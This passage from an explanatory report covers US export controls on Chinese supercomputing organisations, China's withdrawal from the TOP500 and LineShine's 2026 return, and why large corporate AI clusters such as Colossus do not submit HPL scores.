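Suppliers can still apply for a licence to trade with a listed organisation, and BIS sets a review policy for each one. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. For the supercomputing organisations, the licence requirement covers every item under the Export Administration Regulations, not just advanced chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in 2019 that the requirement also applies to suppliers of any nationality.

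The regulations cover anything located in the United States and anything of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American parts, which for most goods going to China means more than 25% of the value. A $10,000 server built in Taiwan would be covered if it contained $3,000 worth of controlled American chips. The foreign direct product rule can also cover goods with no American parts if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS did not apply a special version of this rule to the supercomputing centres until October 2022.

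Listing an organisation does not automatically restrict the separate companies it owns. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

### Three rounds of listings

| Date | Organisations added | Stated reason | Licence review |
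|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); the National Supercomputing Centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Supercomputers "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit (also known as Hygon); Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military customers and ownership; Sugon's stakes in the three chip firms | Presumption of denial |
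| April 2021 | The National Supercomputing Centers in Jinan, Shenzhen and Wuxi; National Supercomputer Center Zhengzhou; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; Sunway Microelectronics; Tianjin Phytium Information Technology | Support for China's military, its modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes | Presumption of denial |

In 2015 BIS named the machines as Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 and said NUDT had built them with American processors and boards. It published no evidence that anyone had used them for nuclear weapons work. The suspicion that someone had was plausible, because NUDT is a military university and American weapons laboratories use their own supercomputers for such work, but the centres also served civilian users.

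BIS gave broader reasons for its 2019 listings. It wrote in the Federal Register (2019) that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its computers, and that a research institute of the Chinese army's general staff owned the Jiangnan Institute. It also described Sugon, Jiangnan and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's exascale development, a reason based on what they could build rather than on how anyone had used a particular machine. BIS listed the three chip firms only because of their ties to Sugon.

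The same notice updated the entry for NUDT, which had been buying goods as Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. The alias was close to the university's real name, since *guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence technology". The new entry also shows a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review, although BIS described the changes only as adding an alias and addresses.

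For the third round, BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives a single explanation for all seven organisations. The explanation joins its allegations with "and/or", so a reader cannot tell whether BIS suspected the Shenzhen centre, for example, of helping with nuclear weapons or only of having military users. BIS may have had classified evidence for all three rounds, but its public justification was weakest in 2021.

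### Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

American restrictions on Tianhe-2 began before the first listing. Intel disclosed in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014 to apply for a licence before shipping chips for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied, and the department refused. NUDT had planned to use newer Intel accelerators to raise Tianhe-2's theoretical peak from 55 petaflop/s to about 100.

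In July 2015 Yutong Lu of NUDT told a conference in Frankfurt that the university would use its own accelerator instead. NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators in each node with two of its own chips, called Matrix-2000, and added 1,792 nodes. A Matrix-2000 has a peak of about 2.5 teraflop/s, compared with 1.0 for the Intel chip it replaced.

The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared on the TOP500 in June 2018 with an HPL score of 61.4 petaflop/s, 1.8 times its old score. It reached 61% of its theoretical peak, almost the same share as before, so the Chinese accelerators worked about as well on this test as the Intel ones had. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years. The machine still depended on Intel, because each node kept its two Intel processors, which supplied about 8% of the peak.

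TaihuLight had used only Chinese processors from the start. It had 40,960 SW26010 chips, each with 260 cores and a peak of about 3.1 teraflop/s. Accounts differ on who designed the chip. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), a report from China's state broadcaster, credits the Jiangnan Institute, while Dongarra's 2016 report on the machine credits the Shanghai design centre. BIS eventually added both organizations to the Entity List.

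### Chinese designs made abroad

Phytium, which grew out of NUDT's processor work, designed its chips in China but relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make the most advanced ones. In April 2021, just before the United States added Phytium to its Entity List, the Washington Post reported that a Chinese military research centre was using a supercomputer with Phytium chips to simulate hypersonic missiles.

The listing cut Phytium off from American design software. It was less clear whether the listing also barred TSMC from making Phytium's chips, because American parts made up little of their value. TSMC nevertheless stopped taking new orders from Phytium within about a week, according to press reports. Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that prepared Phytium's designs for manufacture, also suspended its work, even though Phytium had accounted for about two fifths of its revenue in 2020. Both companies may have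 gone further than the law required because the penalty for a mistake was high.

BIS closed the gap in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied a direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including all 16 from the three rounds. A supplier now needs a licence for a foreign-made item if two conditions are met:

1. The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
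2. The supplier knows that one of the 28 organisations is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into something that one of them makes, buys or orders.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the first condition excludes very little. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts rely on American technology but are made in other countries, where ordinary controls would not cover them.

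Hygon's foreign partner was the American company AMD, which had licensed its processor designs to their two joint ventures, the Chengdu firms that BIS listed in 2019. AMD then stopped providing new technology, but Hygon kept developing the designs it already had. Seven years later, a new TOP500 machine used Hygon's processors, which suggests that a chip company can survive the loss of a foreign designer more easily than the loss of a foreign factory.

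### A legal definition of "supercomputer"

An Entity List designation restricts sales only to the organisation it names. The October 2022 rule also restricted sales for any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. BIS justified this by citing China's rapid progress towards exascale machines and their use in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

For this rule, BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s at 64-bit precision, or at least 200 at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less.

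The volume limit makes this partly a test of density. BIS gives the example of a rack measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet. The space holds 400 such racks, which take up 6,400 square feet of floor. It may include the gaps between racks and may extend over adjacent floors. If each rack held forty ordinary servers from 2017, at about 1 teraflop/s per server, the total would be only 16 petaflop/s, which is below the threshold.

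Fewer than ten machines on the November 2022 TOP500 had a theoretical peak of 100 petaflop/s or more. Two were Chinese: TaihuLight, at 125 petaflop/s, and Tianhe-2A, listed at 100.7. But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date, as the TOP500's founders had recognised. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits and fit easily within the definition's space limit. Every H100 cluster large enough to qualify for Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025 therefore counted as a supercomputer under this definition.

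The 32-bit threshold matters more for newer AI chips. Reaching 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits would take 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 racks, too many to fit in the space. At 32 bits, each rack reaches about 6 petaflop/s, so 34 racks are enough to meet the 32-bit threshold.

The control applies when a supplier knows that certain items will go into such a machine, or help someone design, build, run or repair it. No licence exceptions apply, even for spare parts. BIS refuses licences by default, except for some users headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. It expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year from its new controls on advanced chips, but only five from the supercomputer control. It may have expected so few because it thought most suppliers would not apply, or because the chip controls already covered most of the sales.

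BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the supercomputer control from China and Macau to every country under an American arms embargo. The definition of a supercomputer still stands. The BIS regulations in force in August 2026 had the same speed and volume thresholds as in 2022. BIS issued another rule in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, does not list the definition among the main changes.

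The November rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. It uses a different measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8-bit or 16-bit precision. The threshold for a data centre is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. That is half as many as the supercomputer definition requires, and the new threshold does not depend on 64-bit or 32-bit speed or on the size of the room.

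### Did the restrictions make China self-reliant?

TaihuLight's Chinese processors are unlikely to have been a response to the first listings, though many people saw them that way. The machine took first place on the TOP500 only 16 months after those listings, and a new processor usually takes several years to get from design to mass production. Even the Commerce Department's earlier instruction to Intel came only 22 months before TaihuLight's debut. The United States also had not yet listed the Wuxi centre or either of the organisations credited with designing the chip. Their engineers may have worried that they would be next, but the design must have been well advanced by then.

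TaihuLight's processor also had predecessors. In 2011 the Jinan centre installed Sunway BlueLight, which ran on about 8,600 Chinese processors from the same family and ranked 14th on the TOP500 that November with 796 teraflop/s. Tianhe-1A had already used some of NUDT's own processors in 2010. China's government had made high-end chips a priority in its 2006 science plan, nine years before the first listings.

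Tianhe-2 is better evidence that the restrictions hastened self-reliance, because NUDT had planned to buy from Intel and switched to its own accelerator after the refusal. But Lu could already give the chip's expected speed, about 2.4 teraflop/s, in July 2015, less than a year after Intel received its instruction, so NUDT had probably been working on the design, or at least on the signal processors it came from, for some time. The refusal forced NUDT to put the chip into a very large machine and get software running on it. Otherwise, the chip might have remained a research project for years.

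Comparing the two machines suggests that the early restrictions sped up the use of Chinese chips where a centre had relied on imports, but made little difference where it had not. The restrictions did not start the Chinese processor programme, which was already producing chips when they were imposed.

The restrictions of 2021 and 2022 are harder to judge. They affected manufacturing, where China had weaker domestic alternatives because its factories could not match TSMC's most advanced processes. In the short run, they probably left Phytium with worse chips. Over a longer period, the loss of TSMC gave Chinese designers a strong reason to order from Chinese factories, and gave those factories more money and experience to improve with. It also gave supercomputing centres a reason not to reveal who makes their chips, so outsiders have little evidence of whether Chinese factories benefited in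 this way.

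## Why did China's largest machines leave the list, and why did one return in 2026?

China's supercomputing centres stopped submitting their largest new machines to the TOP500 after 2018, but they kept building them. Chinese companies went on submitting ordinary clusters for about four more years. Published dates for the withdrawal range from 2017 to 2023, mostly because few writers distinguish the centres' withdrawal from the companies'.

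### When the submissions stopped

According to insideHPC (2025), China stopped taking part in 2017, the last year one of its machines led the list. That is too early, because Tianhe-2A entered in June 2018. Jon Peddie Research dates the last submission to 2019, which is about right for the flagship machines. DatacenterDynamics, citing the trade publication HPCwire, reported that two Chinese systems were on a provisional version of the list that year, with scores of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s. Their owners withdrew them before publication. Either machine would have easily beaten Summit, which led the list with 148.6 petaflop/s, so falling behind was not why the centres left.

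The number of Chinese systems, most of them commercial clusters, fell later and more slowly.

| Edition | Chinese systems |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 |
| November 2021 | 173 |
| June 2022 | 173 |
| November 2022 | 162 |
| June 2023 | 134 |
| November 2024 | 63 |
| June 2025 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 31 |
| November 2026 | 18 |

The two 2022 figures are from TOP500's *ORNL’S EXAFLOP MACHINE FRONTIER KEEPS TOP SPOT* (2022), and the November 2021 figure is from *TOP500新增28套超算*, an analysis on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. The count stayed at 173 for six months even though 39 new machines entered the list and pushed out as many old ones, so China was probably still adding about as many systems as it lost. TechSpot reported that by June 2023 China had added just one system that year. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that the Chinese manufacturer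 Lenovo was still submitting machines, but only ones outside China. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the halt to 2023, which fits the commercial clusters well.

Since then, old machines have been dropping off the list without being replaced. Eastmoney found that the machines that left in November 2026, half of them Chinese, had been on the list for an average of 5.4 years, and that most had Intel processors released between 2017 and 2019. The fall from 173 systems to 18 is therefore not evidence that China has less computing power than before.

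### What is known about OceanLight

Before the withdrawal, China had been fairly open about its exascale plans. It had three competing projects, and TOP500 reported when the last of their prototypes started up. Computer scientist Qian Depei publicly described the programme's targets, including a theoretical peak of one exaflop/s, 10 petabytes of memory and 30 gigaflop/s per watt. TOP500 noted at the time that most other countries were instead aiming for one exaflop/s on LINPACK.

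The best-documented unlisted machine is TaihuLight's successor, which outsiders call Sunway OceanLight. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports Gordon Bell Prize-winning work on the machine and gives its size as 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or 41.9 million cores in total. Each processor had 96 gigabytes of memory, which it could read at about 307 gigabytes per second.

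Their program simulated a quantum computer. Google had claimed in 2019 that its Sycamore quantum processor took 200 seconds to do a task that would take Summit 10,000 years. Liu and colleagues wrote their circuits as networks of tables of numbers, which a computer can combine in steps much like matrix multiplication. For their largest circuit, they cut the network into about a billion independent pieces. The processors worked on these separately and only had to add up the results at the end.

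On that circuit, OceanLight ran at 1.2 exaflop/s with 32-bit numbers, 80% of its peak, and at 4.4 exaflop/s with a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. The researchers averaged three timed runs and counted the arithmetic operations in the program. They used this count because it was more cautious than the totals from the processors' own counters, which were 10–20% higher. Simulating Sycamore took 304 seconds. The machine ran at only 4% of its 32-bit peak because Sycamore's circuit produced awkwardly shaped tables and the processors spent most of their time waiting for memory.

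The 1.2 exaflop/s was measured, but it isn't an HPL score, because the run used 32-bit numbers instead of HPL's 64-bit ones and relied much less on the network. *New Sunway*, Lockwood's collection of the machine's specifications, lists a 64-bit peak of about 14 teraflop/s per processor, or about 1.5 exaflop/s for all 107,520. TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on HPL. At the same percentage, OceanLight would score roughly 1.1 exaflop/s.

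Second-hand reports give a similar figure. In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that OceanLight had a peak of about 1.3 exaflop/s and a sustained speed of 1.05 exaflop/s. David Kahaner, whose earlier report on Japan supplied data for the first TOP500, gave the same figures at a conference that November. HPCwire said several sources had confirmed the main details. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) puts the HPL score at 1.22 exaflop/s. The peak of 1.3 is lower than the hardware described in the paper would suggest, so the run Kahaner described may have used only part of the machine.

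### Tianhe-3 and other unlisted machines

There is less evidence about the speed of Tianhe-3, the National University of Defense Technology's successor to Tianhe-2A. It combined Phytium processors with the university's own accelerators. Kahaner gave it a peak of 1.7 exaflop/s and an HPL score of 1.3 exaflop/s, but he had learned of the result informally and said, "We were just told the day before yesterday."

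Morgan gives higher figures for a version with newer accelerators, which was apparently complete by December 2023. The two sets of figures may not describe the same machine.

| Machine | Speed (exaflop/s) | Precision | How the figure was obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 1.2 | 32-bit | Measured in a quantum circuit simulation | Liu and colleagues |
| OceanLight | 4.4 | 32- and 16-bit | Measured in the same simulation | Liu and colleagues |
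| OceanLight | 1.05 | 64-bit | Second-hand report of an HPL run | DatacenterDynamics |
| OceanLight | 1.22 | 64-bit | Later estimate of the HPL score | Morgan |
| Tianhe-3 | 1.3 | 64-bit | Second-hand report of an HPL run | DatacenterDynamics |
| Tianhe-3 | 1.57 | 64-bit | Later estimate of the HPL score | Morgan |

In 2022, Jack Dongarra told the South China Morning Post that research papers proved these machines existed, but that without benchmark runs their performance "remains a mystery" (*No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*). He later sounded much surer, although nobody had submitted a score in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* quotes what he told the Wall Street Journal when the American machine Frontier led the list: "The Chinese have machines that are faster". If Kahaner's figures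 are right, Tianhe-3 exceeded Frontier's first score of 1.10 exaflop/s, OceanLight fell slightly short of it, and both reached an exaflop/s before Frontier did.

If the two machines were listed with Kahaner's scores, they would rank fourth and fifth on the November 2026 list and raise China's share of the combined speed from 12% to 21%. With Morgan's higher estimates, the share would be 23%. The United States would still be ahead, with about a third.

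Scientific papers mention other large Chinese machines. One is ORISE, which has a theoretical peak of 200 petaflop/s, according to *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026). It has 7,086 nodes, each with a Hygon processor and four Hygon accelerators. Even at half its peak, it would rank in the top 30. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes tests on two "Exascale" computers, LineShine and a machine of 5,632 nodes called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. Authors sometimes use "exascale" for lower-precision speeds, so the second machine might not reach an exaflop/s on HPL.

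### Explanations for the silence

Most explanations involve American sanctions. In the South China Morning Post's 2022 article *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, an unnamed Chinese scientist said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. The article also quotes a warning, from a commentary in the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, that companies that did well on the list "may be blacklisted by the US". Dongarra gave the Wall Street Journal a similar reason, according to Asia Financial.

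The fear was reasonable, since the US Commerce Department had cited exascale development as one reason for its 2019 listings, and a record score would have been further evidence of such development. The timing also fits, since the two provisional entries disappeared from the TOP500 that same year. The third round of listings, in April 2021, came too late to be the original cause, because OceanLight was reportedly running by March of that year.

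Dongarra has also said for years that Chinese researchers told him they "weren't permitted to submit", according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, was unsure in 2022 whether there was any order from above, because some universities were still submitting results. Both accounts could be right if the order applied only to the flagship machines. That would also explain why commercial clusters kept entering the list for several years after the flagships stopped doing so.

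The papers make a general desire for secrecy a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues published the number of processors, the chip's design and its memory speed, which are enough for any specialist to estimate an HPL score. A submission would have added little technical information, but it would have put China at the top of a list that politicians and journalists read. Morgan thinks China deliberately let enough information reach American experts for word to spread. Whether or not it did, China seems to have cared more about avoiding publicity than about hiding the hardware.

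China's own ranking of its 100 fastest supercomputers supports this. The 2023 edition left out owners' names and had no exaflop machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. insideHPC found the exascale machines missing from a later edition too, so the centres were not just boycotting a foreign list.

### LineShine's design

In 2021 Kahaner described a plan for a two-exaflop system at the Shenzhen centre, built by Sugon with Hygon processors and due in 2022. He expected a delay because Hygon had lost AMD's help. Work on LineShine's hardware started in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). LineShine probably replaced the planned Sugon machine, since it is at the same centre and has about the same speed.

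The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built LineShine without separate accelerators. The machine scored 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, 80% of its peak, using 13.79 million cores and 42.2 megawatts. Each of its LX2 processors has 304 cores and 256 gigabytes of slower memory in addition to its fast memory. Dongarra gives a figure of 690 watts per processor, so the processors would draw about 31 of the 42 megawatts.

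LineShine is less like an ordinary computer than "CPU-only" suggests. *Matrix-PIC* (2026) describes the chip in an earlier pilot system, whose cores each have one unit for vectors and another for 8-by-8 matrices. Multiplying a column of eight numbers by a row of eight and adding the results to a matrix takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. If every core does this once per cycle at 1.55 billion cycles per second, a processor reaches 60.3 teraflop/s, which matches its official peak.

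The peak therefore seems to count only the matrix units. The vector units are about a quarter as fast, so a program that can't use the matrix units has an effective peak of about 0.7 exaflop/s on the whole machine. This barely affects HPL, which is almost entirely matrix multiplication. Morgan compares the LX2 to a combined processor and graphics chip without the graphics functions.

Sources disagree about the size of LineShine, probably because it was still growing. Papers from April 2026 describe 20,480 nodes as the full machine. The HPL run must have used 22,680 nodes, because at 608 cores each they give exactly the core count on the TOP500. Lockwood infers 23,552 nodes from a network diagram. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) mentions a second phase of construction between April and mid-June that brought the total to about 47,000 processors. At two processors per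 node, this matches Lockwood's figure, so the official run probably used about 96% of the finished machine.

Lu Yutong, the chief designer, wanted one machine for both simulation and AI. Most exascale machines have separate accelerators, and moving data between them and the ordinary processors takes time and makes programming harder. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) says that building matrix units into the processors reduces this problem.

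Scientists were already using the machine when it entered the list. Dongarra counts 14 entries that used it among those submitted for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, and six became finalists. One team screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Another simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, at 24.4 petaflop/s. That is about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used, similar to the machine's percentage of peak on HPCG.

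### Who made the chips?

The Shenzhen centre has not named a company that designed or manufactured the LX2. Dongarra's report, which otherwise describes the hardware in detail, says that the manufacturer and the manufacturing process "are not stated".

Huawei probably helped to design the chip. Morgan credits the centre and Huawei, and Jon Peddie Research calls the chip "Huawei's LX2", according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026). Neither gives an official source, but the software used on LineShine also suggests Huawei's involvement. Researchers have used a mathematics library and a communication library on the machine that Lockwood traces to Huawei. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) also lists Huawei's compiler, BiSheng, among the software used there. An early phase of the project reportedly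 ran on Huawei servers. None of this proves that Huawei designed the chip, since it could have supplied only the software and servers, but Huawei's software would be an odd choice for a competitor's processor.

There is less evidence about who manufactured the chip. Tom's Hardware suggests it was SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, because American controls rule out TSMC, but notes that nobody has confirmed this. The chip uses an instruction set from the British company Arm, so Chinese descriptions of LineShine as entirely domestic need some qualification.

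### Why China submitted it

Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that LineShine's rank did not surprise him. "What I'm surprised by is that they submitted it and want recognition for it", he said. The centre did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The Shenzhen centre may have submitted LineShine because it saw little further risk in doing so. The United States had already put the centre on the Entity List in 2021, and a machine with Chinese chips is less exposed to new controls on American ones. But the centres in Wuxi and Guangzhou were also on the Entity List, and OceanLight also used Chinese processors, yet neither centre submitted a new flagship. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that LineShine was developed without public funding, which might have made disclosure less politically sensitive, but this explanation is hard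 to assess without knowing who paid for the machine.

A more convincing explanation is that China wanted to show that export controls had failed. In the Global Times article *China's supercomputer returns to top of global ranking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Chinese experts presented LineShine as a step towards overcoming foreign restrictions on technology. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, accused China of "hoping we ignore the details", since the machine has no advanced AI chips. Dongarra was more impressed, saying in *China’s LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Ling, 2026) that China could develop technology as good as what already existed, or perhaps better, despite the controls.

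By 2026, LineShine suited this purpose better than the older machines. It could take first place by a wide margin, while OceanLight would have entered around fourth. But OceanLight could have taken first place in 2021, so officials must also have become less worried about the consequences of publicity or more interested in its benefits.

The November 2026 list suggests that they made an exception for LineShine. TOP500 reported no other big system from China. Lu directs the national centre in Guangzhou as well as the one in Shenzhen, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). If she had been free to submit any machine, a newer one from Guangzhou might have followed.

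Eastmoney found only one new Chinese system in that edition, the China Telecom cluster with Hygon and MetaX chips. It was the first new entry with Hygon processors since November 2018, according to ServerNews.

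## Why are the largest AI clusters missing from the TOP500?

China's supercomputing centres left the TOP500, which they had often led, but the big AI and cloud companies "really never started submitting" to it, according to Lockwood (2025) in *SC'25 recap*. Glenn Lockwood helped run Microsoft's supercomputers for training AI, so he knows the industry from the inside, but he now works for VAST Data, a data storage company that sells to it.

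Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, and a company can get much of the publicity without submitting. In May 2020 Microsoft revealed that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. According to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, Microsoft said the machine would have ranked fifth on the list if anyone had submitted a score.

These companies could easily get onto the list. Microsoft's Eagle scored 561.2 petaflop/s with 14,400 H100s, or 39 teraflop/s per chip. At that rate, reaching the 2.857 petaflop/s needed for 500th place in November 2026 would take about 74 H100s, which fit in ten ordinary AI servers. Beating LineShine would take about 56,400 H100s. xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

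### How Colossus might score

If all 200,000 chips in Colossus were H100s, the cluster would have a 64-bit peak of 13.4 exaflop/s, based on NVIDIA's figure of 67 teraflop/s per chip. Eagle reached 66% of its theoretical peak, judging by the June 2025 list as reproduced on Parallel.ru. If xAI had run HPL on all of Colossus at the same efficiency, the cluster would have scored 8.9 exaflop/s, four times LineShine's score.

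That estimate is probably too high, partly because it mixes two definitions of peak. The 66% is a share of the peak that TOP500 lists for Eagle, 847 petaflop/s. This works out to 58.8 teraflop/s per chip, 12% below NVIDIA's figure. Multiplying Eagle's score per chip by 200,000 avoids the problem and gives 7.8 exaflop/s.

Colossus also has almost 14 times as many chips as the Eagle run used, and larger machines tend to lose more time to communication. *Aurora* (2025), a paper on the American exascale machine of that name, reports that each node in the machine's HPL run achieved only 79% of its expected speed. The run used 9,234 nodes, about 87% of the machine, and Aurora's score is 51% of its listed peak. A large machine can get closer to its peak, since LineShine reaches 80% with 45,360 processors. But LineShine's designers had HPL and similar programs in mind, whereas xAI built Colossus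 to train models.

| Assumption for Colossus | HPL score (exaflop/s) | Multiple of LineShine's score |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's peak per chip, Eagle's 66% efficiency | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Eagle's score per chip | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TOP500's peak per chip, Aurora's 51% efficiency | 6.0 | 2.7 |

All three figures are estimates, and a badly tuned first attempt could score below all of them. Still, Colossus would almost certainly have taken first place, because using the TOP500's peak performance per chip, it would need an efficiency of only 19% to overtake LineShine.

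One such entry would also change how much growth appears to have slowed. In November 2025, The Next Platform estimated that if the old trend had continued, the fastest machine on the list would have a peak of about 8 exaflop/s. El Capitan, the leader at the time, had 2.8. Colossus would have about 12 by the TOP500's way of counting, so the largest machines have kept up with the trend if we count those owned by companies.

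### The cost of a run

An HPL run takes a cluster away from paid work or from training the owner's next model. Lockwood calculates that Eagle's run took 1,950 seconds, a little over half an hour. Run time grows with the square root of a machine's size, so a run on all of Colossus would take about two hours. Europe's JUPITER took a similar time, two hours and seven minutes, to reach one exaflop/s. Some older machines without accelerators took much longer because they had a lot of memory relative to their speed. *Simulation-Based Performance Prediction of HPC Applications* (2020) puts the run on Frontera, an American university machine, at 6.5 hours.

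If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, two hours on 200,000 chips would cost roughly $800,000, or about 0.02% of what the cluster could earn in a year. Preparation could cost more. Kramer complained of tuning that lasted weeks or months, and one week on the whole of Colossus would cost $67 million. Engineers can do most of the tuning on a small part of a cluster, but this would take them away from other work.

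Hardware failures add to the cost of an HPL run, because one failed server normally ruins it. If Colossus has 25,000 servers with eight chips each, and each server fails once in five years on average, then a server fails about every hour and three quarters, and a two-hour run has about a one-in-three chance of finishing. JUPITER's record run apparently used all 5,884 of its nodes. Lockwood doubts that any production program will also use every node, because a machine of that size rarely has all of them working.

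A company could avoid most of this trouble by testing part of a cluster, as Microsoft did with Eagle. At Eagle's speed per chip, 56,400 H100s would match LineShine's score in a run of a little over an hour, which would cost about $120,000 in rent. Any of the largest AI companies could afford that, so they must see little value in the title of the world's fastest supercomputer. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (2026) similarly calls running HPL "a distraction" for the owners of private clusters.

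### Rivals and customers

Companies may also want to hide their capacity. A TOP500 entry normally gives the type of processor, the network, the number of cores, and the theoretical and measured speeds. From this, a rival could work out how many chips the owner can run together, and how well. AI companies rarely publish such details. But there is only indirect evidence that they avoid the TOP500 for this reason, and many readily announce how many chips they own.

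Microsoft, for example, never updated Eagle's score, even though it disclosed how fast it was adding computing power. In May 2024 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, said that it was installing the equivalent of five Eagles every month, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*. At 561 petaflop/s per Eagle, one month's additions would have had an HPL score of about 2.8 exaflop/s if Microsoft had connected them all and lost no efficiency. Russinovich also said that the 14,400 chips in Eagle's HPL run had been "just a fraction" of the finished machine. Secrecy better explains the absence of companies that publish nothing at all, such as Apple, none of whose chips are in Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

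A bigger reason is probably that a good HPL score does little to attract customers. A developer that rents an AI cluster wants to know how fast it will train a model or answer users' requests. HPL measures neither, and the developer can rent a few servers and test its own software on them. xAI built Colossus for its own models, so it had even less reason to use a benchmark to attract customers.

A high TOP500 rank once helped a laboratory show politicians that it was spending their money well. Lockwood argues in *HPC In An AI World* that politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processors, the usual kind of AI accelerator) or gigawatts of power, and that neither figure needs a benchmark to prove it. These figures are easier to produce than an HPL score, but they are weaker evidence. A company can announce 100,000 chips before connecting them, whereas an HPL score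 shows that a particular number of chips worked together for the length of the run.

### Chips with little 64-bit speed

Some newer AI clusters would score badly even if their owners ran the test. Each of the 72 accelerators in NVIDIA's GB300 rack, for example, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about a fiftieth as fast in 64-bit arithmetic.

| | H100 | GB300, per chip |
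|---|---|---|
| 64-bit peak (teraflop/s) | 67 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | 989 | 2,500 |
| **Invented cluster** | **200,000 H100s** | **100,000 GB300 chips** |
| 64-bit peak (exaflop/s) | 13.4 | 0.14 |
| 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | 198 | 250 |

The GB300 cluster is the better machine for training AI, even though it has half as many chips. However, it could not exceed 140 petaflop/s on HPL, a sixteenth of LineShine's score. It would reach 92 petaflop/s at Eagle's efficiency, less than any of the 27 machines that scored at least 100 petaflop/s in November 2026. A company that had spent billions of dollars on the cluster would probably not want to publicize that result.

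Its engineers could get a much higher speed by emulating 64-bit arithmetic, for example with the Ozaki scheme, which splits each 64-bit number into several shorter ones. Lockwood reports that TOP500 does not allow the scheme, although it can solve the equations just as accurately. He thinks the ban makes little sense with today's chips. The rule keeps HPL a test of the same kind of arithmetic as in 1993, but it also makes the list underrate machines whose owners would use emulation in practice.

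The rule may change. At the end of 2025, the founders were preparing to hand the list over to SIGHPC, the supercomputing group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and to stay on in a steering committee. Lockwood hopes new people will revise how the list measures performance.

But weak 64-bit arithmetic can't be the original reason the companies are absent, because H100s are very good at HPL and most owners of large H100 clusters did not submit them either. The newer chips' weakness in 64-bit arithmetic gives companies that were already staying away another reason.

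### The companies that do submit

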